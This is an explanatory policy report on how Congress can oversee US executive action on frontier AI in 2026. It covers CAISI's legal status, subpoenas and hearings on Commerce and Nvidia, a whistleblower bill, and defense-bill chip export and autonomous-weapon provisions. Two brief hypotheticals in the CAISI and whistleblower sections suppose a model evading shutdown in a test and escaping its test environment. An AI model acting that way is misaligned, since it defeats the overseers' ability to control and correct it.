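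The director would also have 180 days to define which systems count as frontier systems, and would take part in any White House process on AI policy. That would give CAISI the formal role that Trump's June order left out. The NSA would keep its role under that order, so the two offices could have different lists of dangerous models.

Today a commerce secretary could close CAISI by memorandum. If Congress wrote CAISI into law, closing it would take another act of Congress until that law expired, five years after enactment. Duties with deadlines would be the easiest to enforce. A court can order an agency to publish an overdue definition if someone with a concrete injury sues, but it is much less likely to order the agency to run more or better tests.

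A secretary could also keep the office open with hardly any staff. Congress created the Education Department by statute, but in July 2025 the Supreme Court let the Trump administration go ahead with mass layoffs there while a lawsuit continued. A legal minimum for budget or staffing would make this harder at CAISI, but Obernolte's bill sets neither.

The bill denies CAISI's director any regulatory or enforcement authority and makes publishing test results optional. It also bars any government from using information a company provides for these tests to regulate that company's related activities. This protection may encourage companies to share more. But if a model evaded shutdown in a voluntary test, officials might be unable to use what the company had provided to justify an order against the model under another law.

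The June draft goes much further. It would take CAISI out of NIST, which sets technical standards and does not regulate, and let it write rules for audits, as Bullock explains. This would make CAISI much more useful to a commerce secretary who wanted to act on frontier risks. But neglecting CAISI could also do more damage, because companies and auditors would be waiting for its rules.

### How far Congress can protect the director

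Obernolte's bill and the June draft both let the commerce secretary name CAISI's director. The director's nearest Senate-confirmed superior is the head of NIST, Arvind Raman, who was confirmed in May 2026, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). If CAISI leaves NIST, its director would no longer work under him.

Requiring Senate confirmation for the director would let senators question each nominee under oath and ask for commitments, such as sending them the results of serious tests. It would not stop the administration from firing a director who kept those commitments. It could also leave the post empty for months, or filled by an acting official whom senators had never questioned.

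Congress could let the president fire CAISI's director only for neglect or misconduct. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court struck down a similar rule for the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, who could write rules and punish companies. The Court held that the president must be able to fire such an official at will, but it left more room to protect lower-ranking officials with limited duties. A CAISI director who only ran voluntary tests might qualify for that protection, but one who wrote binding rules and licensed auditors would have a much weaker claim.

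A commission of several members would once have been safer, because the Court had allowed Congress since 1935 to protect commissioners from being fired. In March 2025 Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, despite a law that allowed removal only for cause. That September, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court let her removal take effect while it considered the case. Anyone drafting an AI bill now should assume that a president can fire officials with real power over AI companies, even members of a commission.

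Congress could instead require the president to give notice and reasons before dismissing an official. It had done this for inspectors general, who investigate waste and abuse inside agencies. Trump fired more than a dozen of them in January 2025 without the required 30 days' notice. A federal judge later ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

Protecting the test results may therefore work better than protecting the director. If the law required CAISI to send every serious finding to the relevant committees and the secretary at the same time, firing the director afterward would not hide the finding. Obernolte's bill requires only a yearly report on matters such as CAISI's budget, hiring gaps and emerging AI capabilities.

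### Whether CAISI could finish its tests in time

CAISI's budget matters most under a law that requires a government test before release. The proposal OpenAI published in June 2026, which the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed, would let a company release its model if CAISI missed the testing deadline. A secretary who wanted fewer tests could then leave posts at CAISI unfilled, without repealing anything.

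The institute estimates that there are roughly five frontier laboratories. If each released two major models a year, CAISI would have ten to test. NIST expects eight reports in 2027 with Trump's increase and four without it. If each report covered a different one of these ten models, two would be released without a finished test with the increase, and six without it. These numbers may be too pessimistic, because CAISI can test a model without publishing a report. But some reports will cover Chinese models, and companies may release more than two models each.

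The institute suggests that a missed deadline should lead to a short extension, not automatic permission to release. That would give companies a reason to lobby for a well-staffed CAISI, because understaffing would delay their products. It would also let an administration hold up a company it disliked, unless the law limited the number of extensions.

More money would help, but the institute expects people and secure facilities to be harder to get than ordinary computing power. Testing a finished model is fairly cheap compared with training one, but CAISI needs some of the few people who know how to design the tests, and classified computers for the most sensitive work.

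Hiring will be hard because NIST's request would pay AI research scientists between about $144,000 and $169,000, far less than a leading laboratory pays. Obernolte's bill would let the secretary pay up to 15 experts as much as the vice president's official salary, roughly $290,000. He offered an amendment to remove the limit of 15 but withdrew it, as he had withdrawn the $100 million amendment, because he did not yet know the right number.

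## Can hearings, subpoenas and audits constrain the executive?

A larger CAISI would learn more about frontier models, but Congress would need to use oversight to find out what it had learned. Oversight is difficult when an official refuses to answer, because forcing an answer often takes longer than the dispute that prompted the question.

### The tools and their force

| Tool | Who can use it | If the official refuses |
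|---|---|---|
| Letter asking for information | Any member | Nothing happens unless someone with more power repeats the request |
| Hearing | The committee's chair | The chair can seek a subpoena |
| Subpoena | The chair or a committee majority, depending on the committee's rules | The chamber can vote to hold the official in contempt, or go to court |
| Audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Any member can ask, but GAO gives priority to legal mandates and to committee leaders of both parties | GAO can report the refusal to Congress and sometimes sue |
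| Inspector general's investigation | The inspector general decides, often after a request from Congress | The inspector general can tell Congress |
| Required report | Both chambers, by statute | Committees can complain or cut the agency's budget |
| Hold on a nominee | Any senator | The nominee waits, unless the majority leader spends floor time on a vote |

In 2017 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, advised that individual members of Congress have no authority to conduct oversight. On that view, an agency may decline a request from anyone but a committee chair. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, objected strongly. The White House later promised that agencies would try to answer members of both parties, but nobody can enforce that promise.

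The minority party has a few stronger rights. Its members can question any witness who appears, and in the House they can insist on a day for their own witnesses. The Export Control Reform Act also requires Commerce to share export information with the relevant committees if the chair or senior minority member asks. But the minority cannot choose the subject of a hearing or compel anyone to attend. Hendrix and Jackson (2026) point out in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* that Democrats gain those powers when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027.

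Inspectors general have a legal right to their own agency's records, so they can often see records that a committee cannot. But the president can fire them, as Trump showed in January 2025. Like GAO, they can only recommend changes.

A hold is a senator's notice that he or she will object to approving a nominee quickly. Senator Tommy Tuberville, an Alabama Republican, used holds to delay hundreds of military promotions for most of 2023 to protest a Pentagon policy on travel for abortions. The Pentagon kept the policy, and he gave up. Holds weakened in the fall of 2025, when Senate Republicans changed the rules so that one vote could confirm a large group of lower-ranking nominees. A majority leader who declines to schedule a vote has much more leverage.

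### Why subpoenas are slow

If an official defies a subpoena, the House or Senate can hold him in contempt, a misdemeanor that carries up to a year in jail. But a US attorney, who works for the president, decides whether to prosecute. The Justice Department declined to prosecute two of its own leaders, Eric Holder in 2012 and Merrick Garland in 2024. Former Trump advisers Steve Bannon and Peter Navarro each served four months, but they had defied subpoenas after Trump left office, when the department answered to Biden.

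A committee can also sue to enforce a subpoena. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019. He testified in June 2021, after two years in court and a change of president. Suing would be even harder for the Senate, because the law that lets it sue over subpoenas mostly excludes federal officials acting in their official roles. In theory, either chamber could have its own officers arrest a witness, but neither has done so since the 1930s.

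Subpoenas work better against companies, which can't rely on a friendly prosecutor or claim executive privilege (the president's right to keep some advice confidential). In March 2016 the Senate voted 96–0 to enforce a subpoena against Backpage, a classified advertising site that senators were investigating over sex trafficking. A judge ordered the company to comply that August.

A committee can also find out what Commerce is doing by subpoenaing AI developers, who have the letters Commerce sent them and know what government testers asked for. Developers may be reluctant to volunteer this information while the same officials can restrict their products, but a subpoena gives them an excuse to hand it over.

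### The June letter to Lutnick

The House members who questioned the order against Anthropic had no such power. They were Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu of California, and Republicans Jay Obernolte of California and Scott Franklin of Florida (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). They wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick on 18 June, six days after his order, and requested answers by 26 June. They asked how the order had come about and, according to Duncan's *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions* (2026), whether rival companies should expect similar treatment.

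The table groups the 12 questions in the letter, using the copy from Rep. Liccardo's office, and compares them with what has since become public.

| Question | What is public |
|---|---|
| 1. Which statutes and regulations did Commerce rely on? | Lutnick's order cited two provisions |
| 2. Did Commerce consult other agencies and notify the public first? | There was no interagency review, and Commerce says it did not need one |
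| 3. What facts showed a risk of use by foreign military intelligence? | No facts |
| 4. What technical evaluations supported the order, and who took part in them? | A Commerce official pointed to CAISI but did not describe its findings |
| 5. Did other available models have the same capability, and had Commerce tested them to the same standard? | No official answer, though Anthropic says several weaker models did |
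| 6–7. When did officials first raise concerns, and did they give Anthropic the evidence and a chance to fix the problem? | Press accounts of talks on 12 June |
| 8–10. What were the criteria and timetable for lifting the order, restoring access or granting a license? | No criteria, although Commerce lifted the order on 30 June |
| 11. Who decides whether access can resume? | Lutnick announced the decision |
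| 12. Has Commerce sent similar letters to other developers, or does it plan to, and will it write a general rule? | Commerce expects more rules but has given no timetable |

Lutnick does not appear to have replied publicly. He may have answered in private, since the members had offered a classified meeting. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported his announcement that the controls were over. The announcement referred to an evaluation of "diversion risks" but did not explain how Commerce had measured them. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* made a similar complaint about his earlier letter that partly eased the order.

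Most of the official answers came when Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), discussed his budget at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he told members that other departments review license applications but don't necessarily review "is informed" letters. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, asked about reports that Amazon's chief executive had prompted the order. Kessler would not confirm them, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government had assessed the model's risks itself. When members pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said assessment was the job of CAISI, another part of Commerce.

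Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, doubted that the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in Trump's June executive order. That path is formally voluntary, but his answer implied that a company that declined might face export controls anyway.

The hearing therefore got more out of Commerce in a few hours than the letter is known to have. Kessler also had reason to cooperate, because BIS wanted to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. But he did not have to produce CAISI's assessment, and without it members could not judge whether the order was justified.

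A letter from four committee chairmen, who have more power than other members, did not work much better. In October 2025 they asked BIS to use its authority over communications technology in high-risk sectors, including chipmaking equipment. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, was still asking in July why it had not acted.

### The Nvidia hearings

The investigation into Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers depend on, tests Congress's stronger tools. It concerns hardware, not model safety, but it involves the same commerce secretary and bureau. Several frontier safety bills would also give the secretary emergency powers over models, so his record of enforcement under the powers he already has is relevant.

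Lawmakers suspect that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, diverted advanced Nvidia chips to China in breach of US export controls. *Nvidia Inquiry Turns to Commerce* (Barber, 2026) reports that investigators visited Megaspeed in June 2025, but the Commerce Department did not add the company to the export blacklist until 23 November 2026. Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive the same day, after a brief absence. He had come under scrutiny over an undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of spying for China.

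House committees questioned Huang in private for 11 hours on 1 December. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on Foreign Affairs, said Huang admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had reached China, after earlier denying it. The committee's Republicans said Huang could not recall or did not know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, or what checks it had made on the company. Gioino (2026) reported both accounts in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*.

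At a public Senate Banking Committee hearing two days later, Huang repeated that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. He said this happened further down the supply chain and that Nvidia often could not tell who the final user was. He also revealed that Trump had called him twice during his absence and that Vance had offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Huang maintains that Nvidia followed the export rules, and a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company.

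In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the committee's senior Democrat, said the main questions were how Nvidia had put national security at risk and "why our government let him do that". The public record of the government's role is still limited, but it reflects poorly on the government. Gioino reports that Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025, and that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month on its own initiative. Nvidia says it never received an "is informed" letter about Megaspeed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has blamed Lutnick for not blacklisting Megaspeed sooner.

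If Nvidia is right about the letter, Commerce acted much faster on Anthropic than on Megaspeed. It sent Anthropic an order less than a day after companies began calling officials about Fable 5, but took about 17 months after visiting Megaspeed to restrict it. The delay may have a good explanation, since investigators need evidence of smuggling and may not want to alert a suspect. Lutnick has not yet given his account under oath.

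#### Getting Lutnick to appear

Lutnick agreed to testify on 10 December, then withdrew. Senator Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Banking Committee, called the withdrawal "troubling and potentially telling" and said he was prepared to compel him to testify. A White House official said the same day that Lutnick would accept a new date, according to *US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Testify on Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). The committee then authorized a subpoena in case he does not appear on 17 December.

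Scott's threat worked quickly even though enforcing a subpoena might have taken years. A cabinet secretary who defies a chairman of his own party looks like he is hiding something, and the White House evidently wanted to avoid that conflict. A threat from Democrats may be less effective, because Trump can dismiss their investigations as partisan.

Scott also ordered Commerce to preserve its records on Nvidia and Megaspeed, and asked for a list of every "is informed" letter BIS had issued since 1 January 2025. That list should include the June order to Anthropic and any similar letter to another AI developer. The House members had no power to compel an answer to their last question, but the list could provide part of one.

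Senators plan to ask Lutnick on 17 December why the blacklisting took so long and whether Nvidia influenced the investigators, according to Mollman (2026, *Howard Lutnick’s Nvidia testimony*). Senator Tom Cotton, the Arkansas Republican who chairs the Intelligence Committee, said on 6 December that something had gone "badly wrong" inside the department. Some lawmakers have raised the possibility of taking away Lutnick's export powers, withholding money from Commerce or removing him. The first two would need a law that Trump could veto, and removal would need two-thirds of the Senate.

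The hearing will be one of the last under Republican chairs. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrats' choice for speaker, has promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of Nvidia and of what he calls corruption at Commerce. In their list of planned investigations, Hendrix and Jackson also include Republicans' efforts to find out which officials advised Nvidia's board. Committee subpoenas normally lapse when a Congress ends, so the new chairs will have to issue their own, but they can build on the sworn testimony.

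### What government auditors found

GAO usually reports that agencies carry out at least 70 percent of its recommendations within four years, even though the recommendations are not binding and its audits attract far less attention than the Nvidia hearings.

GAO's December 2023 report, *Artificial Intelligence: Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements*, found that the White House budget office was more than two years past a legal deadline for telling agencies how to use AI responsibly. The office issued the guidance in March 2024. GAO deserves only part of the credit, because Biden's executive order had also set a deadline for that month.

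A second audit, *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (GAO, December 2024), dealt more closely with catastrophic risk. Biden's order had required agencies to assess how AI could endanger services such as power, water and banking. GAO found that none of the assessments fully measured the risks, because none combined the likelihood of an attack or failure with the harm it would do. The Department of Homeland Security agreed to improve its instructions, but a month later Trump revoked the order that required the assessments. GAO can hold an agency to a duty only while that duty exists, so its work on AI would be more useful if Congress put the duties into law.

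### Why whistleblowers matter

Committees can demand a document only if they know or suspect that it exists. Scott could ask about "is informed" letters because exporters know that BIS sends them. A member of Congress who has never heard of a failed safety test will not think to subpoena the result. A few hundred people in AI companies and government testing offices have most of the knowledge about such tests, and neither the White House accord nor Trump's June order requires anyone to publish it.

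Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect a company's current and former employees and contractors who tell a regulator, Congress or their own managers about a violation of federal law or a security flaw that might let someone steal AI technology. It would also protect those who warn that the company has failed to deal with a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company has broken no law.

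Suppose an engineer discovers that a model got out of its test environment and that her company has decided to tell nobody. No federal law requires the company to report it, so she would have trouble claiming protection under existing whistleblower laws, most of which cover violations in particular industries. Under Grassley's bill, she could tell a Senate committee. If the company fired her, she could complain to the Labor Department, and could sue in federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. She could win back her job and receive double her lost pay.

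The bill would also stop companies from using contracts to make workers give up these rights. In 2024 OpenAI dropped agreements under which departing employees could lose their shares if they criticized the company. Workers who expect to earn millions from their shares have a strong reason to stay silent.

The bill would not protect every kind of warning. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, cited Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit Anthropic and warned that an industrywide rush to build self-improving AI could destroy humanity, according to the senator's office (*Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*). A warning about a whole industry may not be specific enough for the bill to cover. The bill also does not cover people who go only to the press.

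Congress would learn more about companies than about the executive branch from Grassley's bill. Older laws protect most federal employees who report wrongdoing, but those who handle classified tests generally have to take their concerns to an inspector general or an intelligence committee. If an inspector general is fired for doing his job, these employees have one fewer person they can safely tell.

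### The dispute over a select committee

Even a well-informed whistleblower might struggle to know which committee to approach. In the Senate, the Commerce Committee oversees CAISI, the Banking Committee oversees export controls, and the Intelligence Committee oversees the NSA. The June order against Anthropic involved at least CAISI and export controls, so no single committee could easily follow how a test result became an export restriction.

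Some Democrats therefore want a select committee, a panel set up for a particular subject. Gallego and Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico both called for a bipartisan one. Luján said Congress needed a dedicated institution to keep up with AI (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*).

John Hickenlooper took up the idea on 19 November in a letter to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, who were competing to lead the new majority. He proposed a panel that would work alongside the existing committees and have the "power and resources" to keep pace with AI. He also suggested outside evaluation of models and a possible ban on recursive self-improvement (Office of Sen. Hickenlooper, 2026).

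His letter added that the committee would help position Democrats as the party Americans trust on AI. That may have appealed to Schumer, who won the leadership race, but it is an awkward argument to make to Republicans. The Senate would create the committee by resolution, which opponents can filibuster, so the 56 Democrats would probably need at least four Republican votes.

Cruz objects to a new committee, and some incoming Democratic chairs also have doubts. Existing committees already have staff, subpoena power and experience with the agencies, while a new one would spend its first months hiring people and settling who handles what. *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (Associated Press, 2026) describes Senate Democrats as looking for the fastest way to set rules for AI, so that delay would be a serious drawback. The chairs would also have to share a popular subject with the new committee.

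The same argument weakened an earlier select committee. When House Democrats proposed one on climate change after the 2018 election, Frank Pallone, the incoming chair of the Energy and Commerce Committee, called it unnecessary. The House created it without the power to issue subpoenas or send bills to the floor. The Senate's Church Committee of 1975 had much stronger powers. It exposed illegal spying on Americans and led to a permanent intelligence committee and a 1978 surveillance law. A select committee on AI would need subpoena power and access to classified tests to add much to what existing committees can do.

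### What political scientists have found

Democrats are likely to hold many more hearings on Trump's AI policy than Republicans did. *Divided We Quarrel* (Parker and Dull, 2009) found that the House investigates more when the president's opponents control it. The effect of those hearings on what a president does is harder to measure.

In *Investigating the President*, Douglas Kriner and Eric Schickler (2014) studied how investigative hearings affect the president's approval rating. They compared approval with the number of hearing days each month, using more than 3,500 hearings from 1953 to 2006 and accounting for the economy and other events. They estimated that 20 more days of hearings in a month lowered approval by about 2.5 percentage points. At that rate, a single day like the Banking Committee's session with Huang would lower Trump's approval by about an eighth of a point.

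Hearings also tend to follow real scandals, which would hurt a president anyway. To separate the two effects, Kriner and Schickler ran a survey experiment in which some people read an allegation attributed to a congressional committee and others read the same allegation without that attribution. The allegation hurt the president more when it came from a committee. But their hearing data end in 2006, and approval ratings have since become much less responsive to events because voters are more loyal to their party. Trump also cannot run again, so a lower rating would influence him mainly through Republicans worried about their own elections in 2028.

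A fall in approval may also leave policy unchanged. Brian Feinstein's *Congress in the Administrative State* (2018) tested the effect of hearings on agencies more directly by tracking problems that outside reviewers had identified. Problems were less likely to recur if a committee had held a hearing on them, though committees may pick problems that are easier to fix, which would make hearings look more effective than they are. An agency embarrassed by a hearing might avoid repeating a lapse such as a late blacklisting. But a hearing is much less likely to make Commerce stop sending private letters to AI companies if the president wants to keep using them.

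## What the annual defense bill can do

Congress needs a statute to stop a practice the president wants to keep, but most bills never become law. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill, has become law every year since 1961. It authorizes military pay and weapons programs, so members of both parties dislike voting against it. They also attach other bills to it that would struggle to get a separate vote.

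Congress passed two of the most important federal laws on AI as part of annual defense bills. The fiscal 2019 bill included the Export Control Reform Act, which Commerce Secretary Lutnick used against Anthropic in June 2026. The fiscal 2021 bill included the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which told NIST to write the voluntary guidelines on AI risk that many companies now use.

Trump vetoed the 2021 defense bill, partly because it did not repeal a law that protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post. Congress overrode the veto by 322 votes to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate, the only override of his first term. He had just lost an election, which made it easier for Republicans to oppose him, but he has not lost an override vote on any other kind of bill.

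The bill has been losing some bipartisan support. The final fiscal 2026 version passed the House by 312 to 112 and the Senate by 77 to 20. In July 2026, many House Democrats opposed the fiscal 2027 version because of its cost and the war with Iran (Bullis, 2026, *House passes $1.14 trillion defense policy bill amid Iran war*). Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, voted against the Senate version in committee for similar reasons, even though it included his amendment on military AI.

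### How a provision survives

Each chamber's Armed Services Committee writes its own version of the bill. Members can propose amendments, but party leaders limit which get a vote. *House blocks NDAA wind permitting amendments* (Picon, 2026) reports that the House Rules Committee blocked several amendments in June 2026, including a bipartisan proposal for an energy security bureau at the State Department. In the Senate, the committee's leaders usually combine the amendments they accept into one package, called a manager's amendment.

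The two chambers then have to agree on one text. A formal conference committee is not supposed to add anything that neither chamber has passed. In most recent years, the senior Republican and Democrat on each Armed Services Committee have instead negotiated in private and introduced the result as a new bill. They can add provisions that neither chamber has voted on and drop provisions that one chamber has passed.

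If a provision falls under another committee, the negotiators normally want that committee's leaders to agree before they include it. For chip exports, those committees are House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking. A few people can therefore block a provision without a recorded vote. Once the final text is out, most members can only vote for or against the whole bill.

The GAIN AI Act failed this way in 2025. Republican Senator Jim Banks of Indiana and Senator Elizabeth Warren had offered it as an amendment to the fiscal 2026 defense bill, according to the Congressional Record's *SA 3714* (2025). It would have required chipmakers to offer advanced AI chips to American customers before selling them to China. The Senate passed its defense bill with the amendment by 77 to 20 that October, as Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) reported. Nvidia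 lobbied against it with White House support, and negotiators removed it. They also left out the override of state AI laws that Trump wanted, so private bargaining does not always help the president.

### What the fiscal 2025 and 2026 acts did

Congress has put AI provisions into the defense bill every year recently, but many of them only ask for information.

| Provision | Act | Effect on the executive |
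|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon must remove DeepSeek and certain other Chinese AI from its systems | 2026 | Binding, with case-by-case waivers |
| The Treasury must restrict American investment in Chinese AI and advanced chips | 2026 | Binding |
| The Pentagon must write security requirements for companies that supply it with AI | 2026 | Binding, but the Pentagon decides much of the content |
| The NSA must have an AI Security Center | 2025 | Binding, though the NSA had already opened one |
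| The Pentagon must tell Congress when it waives its review of an autonomous weapon | 2026 | Notice only |
| The Pentagon must report each year on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys | 2025 | Report only, through 2029 |
| A Pentagon committee must study artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most tasks | 2026 | Study only, due in January 2027 |
| AI should not weaken human control of nuclear weapons | 2025 | Statement of policy, with no penalty |

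The investment rule is the best example of the defense bill writing an executive policy into law. Biden started the program by executive order in 2023, and Trump could have ended it the same way. Since the bill made it law in December 2025, ending it has required another act of Congress.

The reports are useful because committees often don't know which documents to ask for, and a yearly list of autonomous weapons gives them somewhere to start. But neither act required companies to test frontier models for catastrophic risk or limited the Commerce Department's power over developers. The security requirements come closest, but they apply only to companies that want to sell to the Pentagon.

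### Chip sales to China

The largest AI fight over the fiscal 2027 bill is about chips. Trump banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again a few months later. In December he decided to allow sales of the much more powerful H200. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam 2026) describes the January 2026 rule that carried this out. Under the rule, the Commerce Department would review each sale separately, and exports of each chip could not exceed half of that chip's American sales. China could still buy the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200s, about twice what its own factories were expected to make in 2026.

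David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own. His critics replied that a shortage of advanced chips is the main constraint on Chinese AI companies. China's behavior weakens Sacks's argument. Its government told companies to pause their orders of Nvidia's H200 chips and has reportedly required them to buy Chinese chips as well. In the second quarter of 2026, H200 sales in China brought in less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

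Congress responded with three bills. The table compares them with GAIN AI.

| Bill and Senate sponsors | What it would require | What the president could no longer do | Outcome by 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act (Banks, Warren) | Chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before exporting them to China | Approve a sale while American buyers are waiting | Passed the Senate, then dropped in December 2025 |
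| AI OVERWATCH Act (Banks, Warren and others) | No sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months, and 30 days' notice to Congress before other advanced sales | Offer China the best chips in a trade deal | In the House's final text |
| Chip Security Act (Cotton) | Location tracking or inventory checks for exported AI chips, and reports from exporters when chips go astray | Leave tracking to the companies | In the House's final text |
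| MATCH Act (Ricketts, Schumer, Risch, Kim) | American controls on foreign makers of chip equipment if their governments don't adopt matching ones | Exempt allied companies to avoid a dispute | In the House's final text |

GAIN AI still had some influence after it failed. The Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) says the January rule adopted GAIN AI's core principles, and describes AI OVERWATCH as writing the rule's controls into law. That description is generous, since the version Banks introduced would have canceled every license issued under the rule.

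#### How AI OVERWATCH would treat two chips

The version Banks introduced in April, the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), sorts chips mainly by total processing performance, a measure of computing speed used in export rules. A data center chip that scores 4,800 or more would need its own license for export to China. The Commerce Department would have to deny that license if the chip scores 21,000 or more.

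The H200 scores about 15,800, so Commerce could still license it. But Commerce would first have to send two congressional committees a copy of the proposed license, name the buyer, and certify that the buyer would not help China's military or intelligence services, then wait at least 30 days. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, scores about 36,000, so Commerce would have to deny it. The bill would also ban any chip first sold after 1 January 2026 that scored 4,800 or more. This would stop Nvidia from designing a new chip just below the upper limit, as it did with the H20 under earlier rules.

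The April version had no end date for the ban on the best chips, but the ban in the negotiated version reportedly lasts at least 18 months. If that version became law in late December 2026, the ban could expire in June 2028, about seven months before Trump leaves office. It would cover most of his remaining term, but he might still be able to allow sales of those chips once it expired.

The 30-day notice is a weaker limit. Khawam explains that Representative Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who wrote the House version, took the idea from the law on arms sales. Congress can block a sale during the notice period by passing a joint resolution, but the president can veto the resolution. Members have introduced about 300 such resolutions since the 1970s, and none has stopped a sale. In 2019 Trump declared an emergency to skip the waiting period for about $8 billion in arms sales, mostly to Saudi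 Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, then vetoed the resolutions against them.

Informal bargaining has made the arms law more effective than that record suggests. The State Department usually tells the committees about a sale weeks before the official notice, and generally waits if a committee's chair or senior minority member objects. The Commerce Department has no such custom for chips. Democrats will chair both committees from January, so they would probably push Commerce to adopt one, but it could refuse.

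These bills limit how far a president can loosen controls on China, but not his power to impose controls on an American AI developer. So they would not prevent another order like the one against Anthropic's models.

### Where the fiscal 2027 bill stands

The House passed its defense bill on 22 July without comparable chip controls, although its Foreign Affairs Committee had approved AI OVERWATCH by 42 to 2 and a bill similar to Chip Security by 42 to 0. Senate Armed Services chairman Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican, agreed to put all three chip bills in his manager's amendment, but the full Senate did not take up the defense bill before the election.

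Industry groups lobbied to keep the chip bills out of the defense bill. One was the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google. The council and its allies argued that location tracking would make foreign customers distrust American products. Anthropic was an exception, according to Roll Call. It competes with Chinese developers and does not sell chips, so the controls would help its business.

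Senator Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last person whose approval the negotiators needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). He gave it on 3 December, shortly before questioning Nvidia's Jensen Huang in public. By then the MATCH Act had become milder. An earlier version would have banned ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip equipment, from servicing restricted machines in China, but under the new version ASML would need American permission. Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt matching controls. Negotiators also added language on Chinese companies that use advanced chips remotely in other countries, which the Remote Access Security Act was meant to address.

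On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text and the House released its own version. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) noted that the two did not fully match. The House version includes all three chip bills, which Congress was on track to pass within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

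In 2025 the final defense bill left out a measure that the Senate had passed. AI OVERWATCH, which had much the same sponsors and basic idea, reached the final text in 2026 without a Senate vote. The main change was that Huang's relationship with a suspected spy had made it embarrassing to side with Nvidia.

Trump could still object. In January, Sacks reposted a comment calling AI OVERWATCH an assault on presidential authority and added, "Correct." But vetoing the defense bill would also block a military pay raise and much of Trump's own agenda, and he would be defending chip sales to China during a scandal over them.

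### Limits on military AI

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The defense secretary can rewrite it at any time, although a 2023 law requires him to tell Congress within 30 days. On 5 June 2026 Trump told the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to remove "unnecessary barriers" to deploying AI quickly.

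The Senate Armed Services Committee responded a week later by putting the directive's main requirements into its defense bill. Kelly's amendment would effectively override Trump's instruction if it became law, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). The committee approved the whole bill 18 to 9.

Most of the wording came from Democratic Senators Jack Reed of Rhode Island and Chris Coons of Delaware, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee's Republican majority agreed to include it in the basic text, along with parts of a bill by Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat. Operators would have to be able to supervise an autonomous weapon, stop it and take manual control. The weapon would have to record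 how it chose its targets, and the Pentagon would have to track failures and near misses.

The text would not ban lethal autonomous weapons, and it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. A drone could still pick a target and fire without human approval, as long as an operator could step in. Anthropic's contract terms were stricter because they ruled out lethal autonomous warfare. Those terms led the Pentagon to label the company a supply-chain risk.

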